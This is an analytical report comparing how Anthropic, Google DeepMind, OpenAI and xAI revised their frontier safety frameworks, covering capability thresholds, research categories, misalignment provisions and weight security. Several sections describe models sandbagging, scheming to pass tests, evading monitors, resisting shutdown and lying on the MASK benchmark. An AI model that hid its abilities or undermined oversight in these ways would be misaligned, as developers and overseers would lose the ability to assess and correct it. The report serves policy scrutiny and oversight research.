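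In version 2.1, the higher threshold concerned state programmes. Version 3.0 broadened it to any threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, but limited it to weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic revised it again in version 3.3, from May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern".

| | Versions 3.0 to 3.2 | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
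| Help from the model | Significantly helps make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon | Can stand in for a scarce specialist throughout design and deployment |
| Who receives it | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
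| Point of comparison | None given | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic's new wording is more exact, specifying that the specialists are among the world's best and that there are perhaps hundreds of them. The lower bar for damage and the fixed comparison with 2023 both make the threshold easier to cross. Without the fixed comparison, each new model might seem to add little to what existing models already offer.

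However, the new threshold requires more help from the model. A model that halved the time an expert team needed to build a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, but still left the team in need of a leading specialist, could have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. A model that replaced the specialist for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross only the new threshold. Models will probably provide partial help before they can replace a specialist, so the revision seems to have made the threshold harder to cross overall, though the wording alone isn't enough to be sure.

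### Google DeepMind's missing numbers

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* "sharpened" its thresholds and removed figures from two of them. Flynn and colleagues said the aim was to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance and mitigation. The table compares version 2.0 (2025) with version 3.0.

| Threshold | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
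| Accelerating AI research | Can be used, or has been used, to make progress substantially faster "(e.g. 2x)" than in 2020–2024 | Has been used to make progress substantially faster than "historical rates" | Harder to cross |
| Automating AI research | Can automate the whole research process at a competitive cost | Can automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" improving AI capabilities, at a comparable cost | Depends on the meaning of "any" |
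| Help with major cyberattacks | Cuts the resources needed by a factor of ten or more, compared with 2024 AI tools | Helps enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with no generative AI | Unclear |
| Automated cyberattacks | Drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations | No separate threshold | Removed |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | Significantly helps actors with few resources to cause mass casualties | Helps actors with low to medium resources in "reference scenarios", adding expected harm on a severe scale | Covers more actors, otherwise unclear |

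The removal of "can" matters more than the removal of "2x", though the latter has attracted the most attention. Under version 2.0, a model that was able to speed up AI research crossed the threshold whether or not anyone had used it for that. Under version 3.0, the acceleration must already have happened, so the safeguards tied to the threshold may come later. The effect of removing "2x" is uncertain, because the figure was only an example and without it Google DeepMind could set the line at a 50% acceleration or at a tripling.

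The automation threshold may have become easier to cross. If "any team" means at least one team, a model could cross it by replacing a single small group, which is much less than automating the whole research process. If it means every team, the threshold is about as hard to cross as before.

For cyberattacks, version 2.0 gave a figure that an outside tester could at least try to estimate. The new test depends on how much harm Google DeepMind expects, which depends on how well defenders adapt. A model that made attacks ten times cheaper might not cross the threshold if defences improved just as fast. But the new test also compares the model with a world without generative AI, which makes its contribution look larger than a comparison with 2024 tools would. These changes work in opposite directions, and it is unclear from the text which matters more.

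In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels below some of its thresholds but did not restore either figure. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the revision an improvement overall but noted that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Without the figures, outsiders have less basis for disputing the company's conclusion that a model has not reached a threshold.

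## Research categories and early-warning tiers without fixed consequences

A developer can add a risk to its framework and promise only to study it. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. But the framework does not require the company to add a safeguard or hold back a model, whatever the result of a sandbagging test.

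Three questions help show how much a provision like this requires:

- What triggers it?
- What must the developer then do?
- Could an outsider tell if the developer did not do it?

The table applies them to four provisions, with an ordinary capability threshold in the first row for comparison.

| Provision | Trigger | Required response | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons | A model can meaningfully help novices create known threats | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before release | Published test results and information about safeguards |
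| OpenAI's Research Categories | None, because the work is continuous | Study the risk and develop tests for it | Summaries of findings "where feasible" |
| Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels | A model reaches a described level of ability | Assess the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level | Very little |
| Anthropic's list of capabilities to investigate | Anthropic puts a capability on the list | Consult experts and test models, before or after release | Notable results, with updates hoped for every six months |
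| Anthropic's Roadmap goals | A target date | Report whether it met the goal | Dated goals and a public log of changes |

### OpenAI's Research Categories

OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds for risks it calls Tracked Categories. The harm from such a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause in the same way with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced Research Categories for abilities that do not meet these criteria but could still contribute to severe harm.

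The Beta version of the framework tracked four risks: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Three of the five Research Categories come from these risks.

| Research Category | What the model could do | Status in the Beta version | "Potential response" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Tracked, as part of model autonomy | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
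| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Tracked, as part of model autonomy | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and Radiological | Help someone create a radiological threat, or develop or obtain a nuclear one, undetected | Tracked, with chemical and biological threats | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |
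| Sandbagging | Perform differently in safety tests than in real use | No category of its own | Use tests that overcome it, or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability |
| Undermining Safeguards | Deceive its overseers, collude with models that monitor it, or sabotage safeguards | No category of its own | Require safeguards that withstand this behaviour if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |

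The last column lists responses OpenAI might make, but the framework does not specify which findings would prompt them. For autonomous replication, the potential response is to make it a Tracked Category, but OpenAI sets no condition or date for that. OpenAI does promise to develop threat models, improve measurement and share summaries of its findings where feasible for all five categories. The Safety Advisory Group will periodically consider whether the evidence justifies changing the framework or OpenAI's practices.

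The three categories that came from tracked risks loosen OpenAI's safety commitments, because they replaced stronger ones. For example, a nuclear result could previously have stopped a release under the framework, and now it cannot. Sandbagging and Undermining Safeguards tighten the commitments modestly, since OpenAI now has to study them.

OpenAI has a fixed safeguard for part of the danger from long-range autonomy, but it is tied to cybersecurity ability. A model that reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity needs protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI reasons that a model skilled at hacking that could also act alone for long periods might evade the company's monitoring.

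### How a Tracked Capability Level works

Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) require more. The company added two in April 2026 to capture risks of "significant" harm that may appear before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL), where the possible harm is "severe".

One of Google DeepMind's capability levels covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm. The company tests for this before it first releases a new frontier model. If the model has reached the level, the company develops safeguards, tests how well they hold up, and estimates the remaining risk. It can release the model to the public only after an internal governance body finds that risk acceptable.

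The other TCL covers stealth and situational awareness, which are a model's abilities to get around basic oversight and to discover and use facts about its own situation. A model reaches this level if Google DeepMind cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. This wording is cautious because uncertainty alone can trigger it. The company must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from sensitive uses inside Google. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

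A CCL has several further consequences:

- Google DeepMind must write a safety case in addition to its risk assessment.
- It sets an alert threshold to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment.
- It recommends a specific level of security for the model's weights.
- It aims to share information with governments if the model poses a material and unmitigated risk to public safety.

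None of these applies at a TCL. The framework does not require Google DeepMind to announce that a model has reached one or to publish the resulting assessment. If the company finds the remaining risk acceptable, the framework gives outsiders no way to tell whether its study was careful or superficial.

Even so, the TCL for weapons is a tightening because, unlike a Research Category, it can delay a release until the company has reduced the risk.

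### Anthropic's investigation list and autonomy checkpoint

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a list of capabilities that needed "significant investigation" and might call for stronger safeguards. Its only entry was Cyber Operations, defined as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated and destructive cyberattacks. Anthropic promised to consult experts, test its models, and document any notable results alongside its capability reports. It would also consider restricting access to models with advanced cyber abilities or releasing them in phases.

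The goal was to work out thresholds and safeguards for a future version of the policy. Anthropic did not want to fix them in advance because the same abilities help defenders, so stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, has neither the list nor a threshold for cyber operations. Anthropic describes the new version in the policy's changelog as "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a blog post for a summary. The post does not mention the list, so readers don't learn whether the investigation found that no threshold was needed.

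Anthropic may have moved cyber offence to another document. In December 2025, it announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber offence and sorts models into tiers for each risk it covers. Those tiers could be the thresholds that Anthropic had planned to work out. But Anthropic described that framework as its way of complying with the law. It described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of best practice, and that policy no longer includes a plan for dangerous cyber abilities.

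Version 2.2 also had an early-warning tier for autonomy, the checkpoint that had replaced Anthropic's threshold for autonomous replication. Its trigger was fairly exact, since a model would reach it by completing a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. By then, Anthropic would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" its ASL-3 security standard. It would also publish an update on its progress and begin testing for its full AI research thresholds. Outsiders could have checked whether the update appeared, but not whether Anthropic had tried hard enough to meet the security standard.

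Anthropic also dropped the checkpoint in version 3.0. In that version, it wrote that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, below its threshold for automated research. The sentence is still in version 3.4.

### Goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. One goal, due by 1 January 2027, is to move towards comprehensive central records of all critical AI development at Anthropic. AI would search these records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models.

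Anthropic's policy describes the goals in its Roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The policy does require Anthropic to maintain the Roadmap, publish a redacted version and report whether it meets the goals. Anthropic also says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company cannot achieve it.

This makes some of the policy's firmest language weaker than it looks. For models that can automate AI research, the table of safeguards lists measures that Anthropic "will" take, such as keeping the central records and testing its own filters more effectively than outside participants in its bug bounty do. According to a footnote, this column only summarises commitments made elsewhere and adds none. Most of the measures match goals in the Roadmap, which Anthropic has explicitly declined to promise to meet.

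Systematic alignment assessments, which examine how Anthropic's Claude models tend to behave, are one example. The table in version 3.4 lists them as something Anthropic will do. They were also part of a Roadmap goal that Anthropic retired on 19 October 2026, according to its *Previous goals*. Anthropic still carries out the assessments, but no dated goal now covers them.

The Roadmap is nevertheless the easiest of the four provisions for outsiders to follow. When Anthropic postponed part of a security project from May to September 2026, it logged the change and gave its reasons. A TCL carries a firmer obligation than the Roadmap but gives outsiders less to see.

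### A first step or cheap coverage

Developers have good reason to name a risk before deciding what to do about it, because a threshold set too early may have to be changed. Anthropic, for example, set a threshold for autonomous replication partly to have "some threshold" while it learned more about the danger, and demoted it to a checkpoint a year later.

Measurement can be hard even for risks that developers have studied for years. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A precise threshold for sandbagging would probably be even harder to defend.

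The research organisation GovAI makes a similar argument about Anthropic's whole rewrite in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice", but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The opposing view is that these provisions make a framework look more complete while requiring almost nothing of the developer. A developer already has good reason to study sandbagging, because a model that hides its abilities makes all the developer's other tests less reliable. Promising to do so adds little unless the promise includes a deadline or a minimum amount of work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, lists the Research Categories under "Noncentral stuff". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote "We need new words for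 things", objecting that Anthropic's policy puts "public goals" that are not commitments beside commitments that are not binding either.

Immature measurement is a good reason to leave a threshold open, but it doesn't explain why the study has no deadline. OpenAI could promise to decide by a certain date whether autonomous replication should become a Tracked Category, and to publish its reasons. It could also make some of the potential responses binding now. For instance, it could commit to assuming the cautious upper bound on a model's abilities if it finds that the model is sandbagging, which would not require a precise threshold.

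The argument is also weaker for risks that a developer had already been tracking. On nuclear weapons, OpenAI says that it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and that anyone building a weapon would also need scarce material and equipment. These are reasonable grounds for giving the risk less priority, but the same obstacles existed in 2023, when OpenAI tracked it.

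### What became of the exploratory items

If these provisions are first steps, some of them should later gain consequences, and one clearly has. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind combined its exploratory work on misalignment, including its early approach to deceptive alignment, with AI research in a single domain. It also set out how it would assess and reduce the risk at the new TCL.

An "exploratory" label does not always mean that a provision lacks consequences, as Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation shows.

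The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still appears to be in force, so its five Research Categories have the same status on paper as they did then. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control as a risk, which it defines to include models that people cannot reliably shut down or that evade their developer's controls. This overlaps with autonomous replication, but including the risk there does not make autonomous replication a Tracked Category, which would have thresholds that could stop a release.

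Anthropic's policy no longer includes its two items, the cyber entry and the autonomy checkpoint, although the cyber entry may survive in the compliance framework. Of the eight items, one gained consequences, five stayed the same and two were removed. The sample is small, and Google DeepMind's revision shows that an item can gain consequences later, but most so far have not.

Cybersecurity shows how much the type of provision can affect a company's response. OpenAI had a fixed cybersecurity threshold, and it said the chance that Astra might meet it "added urgency" to its work on safeguards. Under the cybersecurity entry in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a similar finding would have required further assessment and a written record, but Anthropic would have decided whether to add any safeguards.

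## Provisions on misalignment and deceptive behaviour

Most capability thresholds describe what a model could help a person do, such as make a weapon or break into a network. Misalignment means a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. To assess it, a developer has to find out what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and a deceptive model may behave better in tests than in real use. The first frameworks contained little about misalignment. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have since written provisions on it, which differ in the evidence they require and in what happens if the developer cannot produce that evidence.

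### Why misuse came first

Google DeepMind acknowledged in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the first version of its framework had focused mainly on misuse, meaning people using a released or stolen model to cause harm. OpenAI and Anthropic did cover a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, but this concerns the model's capabilities rather than its inclination to use them.

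Early models could do little harm without a person directing them. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. It expected this to change because its systems were "increasingly agentic", meaning more able to carry out tasks on their own.

Misalignment is also harder to test for. A developer can check whether a model answers virology questions or breaks into a practice network, but has no comparable test for a model's aims. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) called loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify" and warned that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test.

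### OpenAI's five claims

The Beta version of OpenAI's framework had one sentence on alignment, which Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. For models with Critical risk, OpenAI said it needed "dependable evidence" that the model would not start tasks at that level of risk unless explicitly told to. Taken literally, this is a demanding standard, but OpenAI did not explain how it would get the evidence or how dependable it had to be.

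Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lists five claims that the company could make about a model, with examples of evidence for each.

| Claim | What OpenAI would have to show | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harm on its own | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| Value alignment | The model applies human values in new situations and shows very few signs of deception or scheming | Red-teamers look for harmful actions; earlier deployments show no significant failures |
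| Instruction alignment | The model follows even vague instructions, and these rule out severe harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests in which the model does as instructed |
| Reliable and robust system oversight | People and AI monitors detect and prevent harmful actions | Monitors catch red-teamers who play a hostile agent |
| System architecture | The model lacks the access or permissions it would need | Red-teamers test the restrictions |

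OpenAI must address every plausible known way a misaligned model could cause severe harm, but it needs to establish only "one or more" of the claims for each. For example, it could rely on restricted permissions without showing that the model has good values.

Stein-Perlman points out that only the High threshold for cybersecurity clearly triggers this requirement. A model that reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement needs only security controls, although he tentatively favours requiring protection against misalignment too.

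If the evidence falls short, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or different deployment conditions. It tries to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice, though the board can reverse that decision.

Even so, version 2 tightened OpenAI's commitments. For cybersecurity, protection against misalignment now starts at the High level instead of Critical, and outsiders can compare OpenAI's evidence with a published list. At the Critical level, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and said its approach would have to withstand both misalignment and malicious people.

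### Whether good behaviour in tests is enough

Stein-Perlman objected in April 2025 that OpenAI could meet the new requirement with behavioural tests alone. The evidence listed for value alignment and instruction alignment is all about behaviour, either the model's in tests or that of models already in use. A scheming model, one that hides its real aims, has a reason to behave well whenever it might be in a test, so good results could come from either an aligned model or a scheming one. Since one claim can be enough, OpenAI would not have to provide any other kind of evidence.

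He also objected that OpenAI does not specify how much assurance it needs. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that would suit any danger but gives readers no way to tell when OpenAI has met it.

OpenAI could answer that its list is only illustrative and that it must address every plausible route to harm. If it thinks a model could plausibly fake good behaviour, good behaviour in tests cannot rule that route out. OpenAI also studies whether models undermine their safeguards, as one of its Research Categories. But the framework allows OpenAI to accept behavioural evidence alone, so the objection is right about the text. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly answered the objection.

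In practice, OpenAI has used monitoring as well as tests of behaviour. The monitoring, which it introduced in 2026, would support its claim about oversight, which can hold even if a model has bad aims. Stein-Perlman was more open to this claim and the one about system architecture, though he expected OpenAI's assessments of both to have serious flaws. He still thought the new provisions were much better than the single sentence in the Beta version.

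### Google DeepMind's move from research to approval

Google DeepMind has revised its provisions on misalignment three times, as the table shows.

| Version | Provision | Evidence | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | None | None | Nothing specified |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | An initial approach to deceptive alignment | Whether a model can reason well enough to undermine human control without safeguards | The company explores automated monitoring |
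| 3.0 (September 2025) | Safety cases for advanced AI research abilities also address misalignment | A detailed analysis showing that risk is at a manageable level | The model does not pass the review required before external launch or large-scale internal use |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | A Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness | Safeguards make the risk acceptable, or the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies | No external or high-risk internal deployment, though development may continue |

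In version 2.0, Google DeepMind defined deceptive alignment as the risk of an autonomous system "deliberately undermining human control". It proposed monitoring models for signs that they were using their reasoning to do this. The company did not expect monitoring to remain sufficient as models improved, and called for research into other safeguards. It said it did not know how likely models were to develop such abilities but thought developers should prepare for them.

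This was mostly a plan for research. The same revision introduced safety cases that a governance body had to approve before general release, but only for models that reached a misuse threshold. Evidence that a model could deceive its overseers did not lead to the same review.

Version 3.0 extended these reviews to misalignment through the thresholds for AI research. Flynn and colleagues explained that models with such abilities might act without direction and that companies would probably use them to develop further AI. The new provisions address scenarios in which a model interferes with people's ability to direct, modify or shut it down. Google DeepMind attributed the revision to research, outside collaboration and experience with earlier versions, and did not cite any incident involving a model.

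In version 3.1, Google DeepMind replaced the exploratory levels from version 2.0 with the TCL for stealth and situational awareness, which has firmer consequences. The company can accept the remaining risk if it either shows that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough or concludes that the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would create a material risk of significant harm.

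Stein-Perlman's objection to OpenAI's framework could also be made against the second option, because much of the evidence about a model's tendencies comes from its behaviour. Google DeepMind at least states how confident it must be. For models that reach a CCL for AI research, it can consider their tendencies, but it must also write a safety case and conclude that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

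### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them. If it could not, the policy's opening commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate protection would apply.

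Anthropic tried out this kind of argument before any model crossed the threshold. Its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and draws mainly on evidence up to 20 August 2025. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It argued that the conclusion would also hold for future models within a specified scope.

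Anthropic later pledged to write such reports on more capable models. The pledge had an earlier trigger than version 2.2, so it covered Opus 4.6 even though Anthropic judged that model to be below the threshold. Anthropic said it made the pledge because it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, not because of an incident. It pledged only to write the reports and did not commit to holding back a model if a report was unfavourable.

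The reports draw on other evidence besides behavioural tests. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) first gives reasons to expect little dangerous misalignment, including the company's experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty of deliberately producing research models with coherent or subtle misalignment. It then presents the company's alignment assessments, which found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts.

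This partly addresses the problem with behavioural evidence, because that problem is serious only if the model was likely to be scheming in the first place. But experience with earlier models is less reassuring when a new model is much more capable or was trained differently.

Outsiders have seen more of this evidence than Anthropic has published. In its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), METR says it received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report, a draft of an internal team's critical review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

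Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers misalignment in "high-stakes settings", where the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A pass-or-fail test might not have shown this change if the model had passed both times.

### xAI's pass mark for honesty

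xAI went further than the other three developers in one respect, by giving its loss-of-control provision a number. It used MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The test has 1,000 questions and works in three steps, described in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025):

1. The tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful and records its answer.
2. The tester asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes.
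3. The tester compares the two. An answer counts as dishonest if the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

In February 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) gave a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK benchmark as an example of a possible threshold. It also gave example limits on how strongly a model's preferences could favour gaining power or spreading similar AIs, and an example minimum score for letting people change its values. In August, xAI made the MASK threshold a condition for deployment, requiring a rate of "less than 1 out of 2", and dropped the other examples, which were more directly about a model's aims.

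The pass mark was very lenient. A lie rate below 50% does not mean that the model is honest more than half the time, because refusals, evasions and cases where the model has no consistent belief also count as not lying. Stein-Perlman (2025) reports in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that an earlier model, Grok 2, lied on 63% of questions, was honest on 14%, and did neither on 23%.

A model could pass while lying nearly twice as often as it was honest. If it lied on 499 of the 1,000 questions and, like Grok 2, neither lied nor was honest on 230, it would be honest on only 271.

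| Model | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63% | No, but xAI had not yet set the pass mark |
| Grok 4 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No, but xAI released it |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | Yes |

Grok 4 scored 43% even though xAI had added a standing instruction to be honest, its main safeguard against deception. *The MASK Benchmark*, the paper that introduced the test, reports that telling models to "always be honest" improved honesty by only about 12% and that they still lied in many cases. Based on the figures in The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, Grok 4.1 with reasoning passed by about one percentage point, so it could be more dishonest than Grok 4 without breaking the rule.

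xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1 about a week after it published the pass mark. It argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas, and that the MASK result was not a serious concern because people would use the model mainly for coding. Stein-Perlman replied that the pass mark had no exception for a model's abilities or purpose. But elsewhere in the framework, xAI says that the expected benefits of a particular type of release may outweigh the risk shown by a benchmark. A failed test therefore did not necessarily block a release, although the reasons that Stein-Perlman quotes concern low risk and not benefits.

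He mainly objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. It measures whether a model lies to meet the demands of its situation, but he argued that the greatest danger comes from a model that pursues its own aims and acts honestly to gain people's trust. If he is right, even a pass mark of 5% would have provided little protection. When he reposted the critique a week later, he wrote that xAI had not replied and that he had heard no disagreement.

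xAI kept the pass mark in its December 2025 *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote to comply with California's law. By April 2026 it was using a modified version of MASK and penalising deception and other harmful tendencies during training, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). The changed test makes scores harder to compare with earlier ones.

xAI removed the number in June 2026. Its new *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) borrows terms from the EU Code and requires xAI to determine that risks are "acceptable", with a margin of safety. For loss of control, the evidence includes behavioural tests, simulated deployments in controlled environments, and monitoring after release. If the risks are not acceptable, xAI will not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model.

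The new rule is broader because it covers development as well as deployment and draws on more kinds of evidence. It is also harder to check, since xAI decides what is acceptable and gives no figure for loss of control. xAI published no explanation for the change. It still runs MASK, but no MASK score would now by itself put a model in breach of the framework. On 17 August, xAI corrected the MASK results in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), five days after the card's original date.

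## Security requirements for model weights

Most safeguards against misuse fail once someone steals a model's weights. A thief can avoid the developer's filters and also remove the model's trained refusals. Google DeepMind gives the removal of refusals as its reason for attaching security levels to its capability thresholds. Anthropic adds, in its report on putting ASL-3 into effect, that a thief would have unlimited access to the model. The weapons scenarios Anthropic considers depend on that kind of access because they involve long exchanges rather than single answers.

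A developer can often patch a jailbreak within days or weeks, but it cannot recall weights that someone has copied. Most security commitments therefore aim to prevent theft, and their most important feature is which thieves they are meant to stop.

### The RAND levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* grades security by the most capable attacker it would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
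|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or untargeted attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

RAND also lists concrete measures for each level. Google DeepMind adopts only the goals and principles, and points out that RAND did not intend the measures as a complete standard. A framework that names SL3 may therefore commit the developer to resisting the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, without giving outsiders a list of measures to check the developer against.

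### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind raised its recommended level for misuse risks in version 3.1 of its framework and left the levels for AI research alone.

| Threshold | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | SL2 | SL2+ | Recommendation |
| Cyberattacks | SL2 | SL2+ | Recommendation |
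| Harmful manipulation | No threshold (SL2 in version 3.0) | SL2+ | Recommendation |
| Accelerating AI research | SL3 | SL3 | Recommendation |
| Automating AI research | SL4 | SL4 | Recommendation that the whole field must take on |
| Tracked Capability Levels | Did not exist | No named level | Google DeepMind judges whether security is adequate |

Google DeepMind devised SL2+, which supplements SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. According to Google DeepMind, these may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, checks of training data for tampering, and round-the-clock response to intrusions.

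On RAND's scale, insiders and organised criminals belong to SL3. SL2+ is therefore aimed at roughly the same attackers as SL3, but without a commitment to SL3 protection. Google DeepMind lists measures to prevent "unilateral access", meaning access by one person acting alone, only at its SL3. This could matter a good deal, because an employee who can reach the weights alone is an obvious insider threat, and it is unclear how well SL2+ would stop such an employee. Still, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts the new level as a real strengthening, particularly as AI companies come to take insider threats more seriously.

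None of the levels is a firm requirement. Google DeepMind describes them as the minimum that the whole field should apply. Under version 3.1, however, they help determine whether a model's risk is acceptable. The company has to make that judgment once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, and for security it covers further development as well as release. The model passes on security if its protection has reached the recommended level, or if Google DeepMind "otherwise" finds the protection adequate. One possible ground for finding it adequate is that it matches the protection of similar models, so weak security across the industry could justify the same at Google.

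The exceptions have also changed. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it might adjust a level if, for example, a model was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. In version 3.1, the example is a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. This exception is easier to use because it applies even if the public models have demonstrably contributed to severe risks. However, Google DeepMind also dropped a sentence warning that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

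### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic set its requirements using its own scale. In version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic defined the ASL-3 Security Standard as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope were:

- hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups and terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
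- Anthropic's own employees, with one exception
- state programmes that attack widely without singling out a target

State programmes that specifically target Anthropic were out of scope, as were about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase the harm these attackers could do.

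To meet the standard, Anthropic had to map the threats, follow recognised security frameworks, plan audits, and show that partners hosting its models met the same criteria. It expected that 5–10% of its employees would need to work on security or related tasks.

This version replaced a list of specific measures with a description of the required result. Anthropic explained in its changelog that it wanted to adapt its safeguards more easily as its understanding improved. The new version also dropped a commitment at the lower ASL-2 level to protect against distillation, which means training another model on a model's outputs. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical review, pointed out that the policy had also narrowed from "containment", which covers both theft and a model copying itself out of the company, to security alone. The review conceded that this made little difference at ASL-3.

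### The insiders that version 2.2 left out

The exception for employees originally covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened it in version 2.2 to cover all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote.

In the footnote, Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard no longer covered, for example, an engineer who used those systems for work, though it still covered a salesperson trying to break into them.

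Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic justified the exclusion by pointing to the threats ASL-3 was meant to address. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to allow this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic argued that they did not change the risk much. For automated AI research, the main danger was an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require theft.

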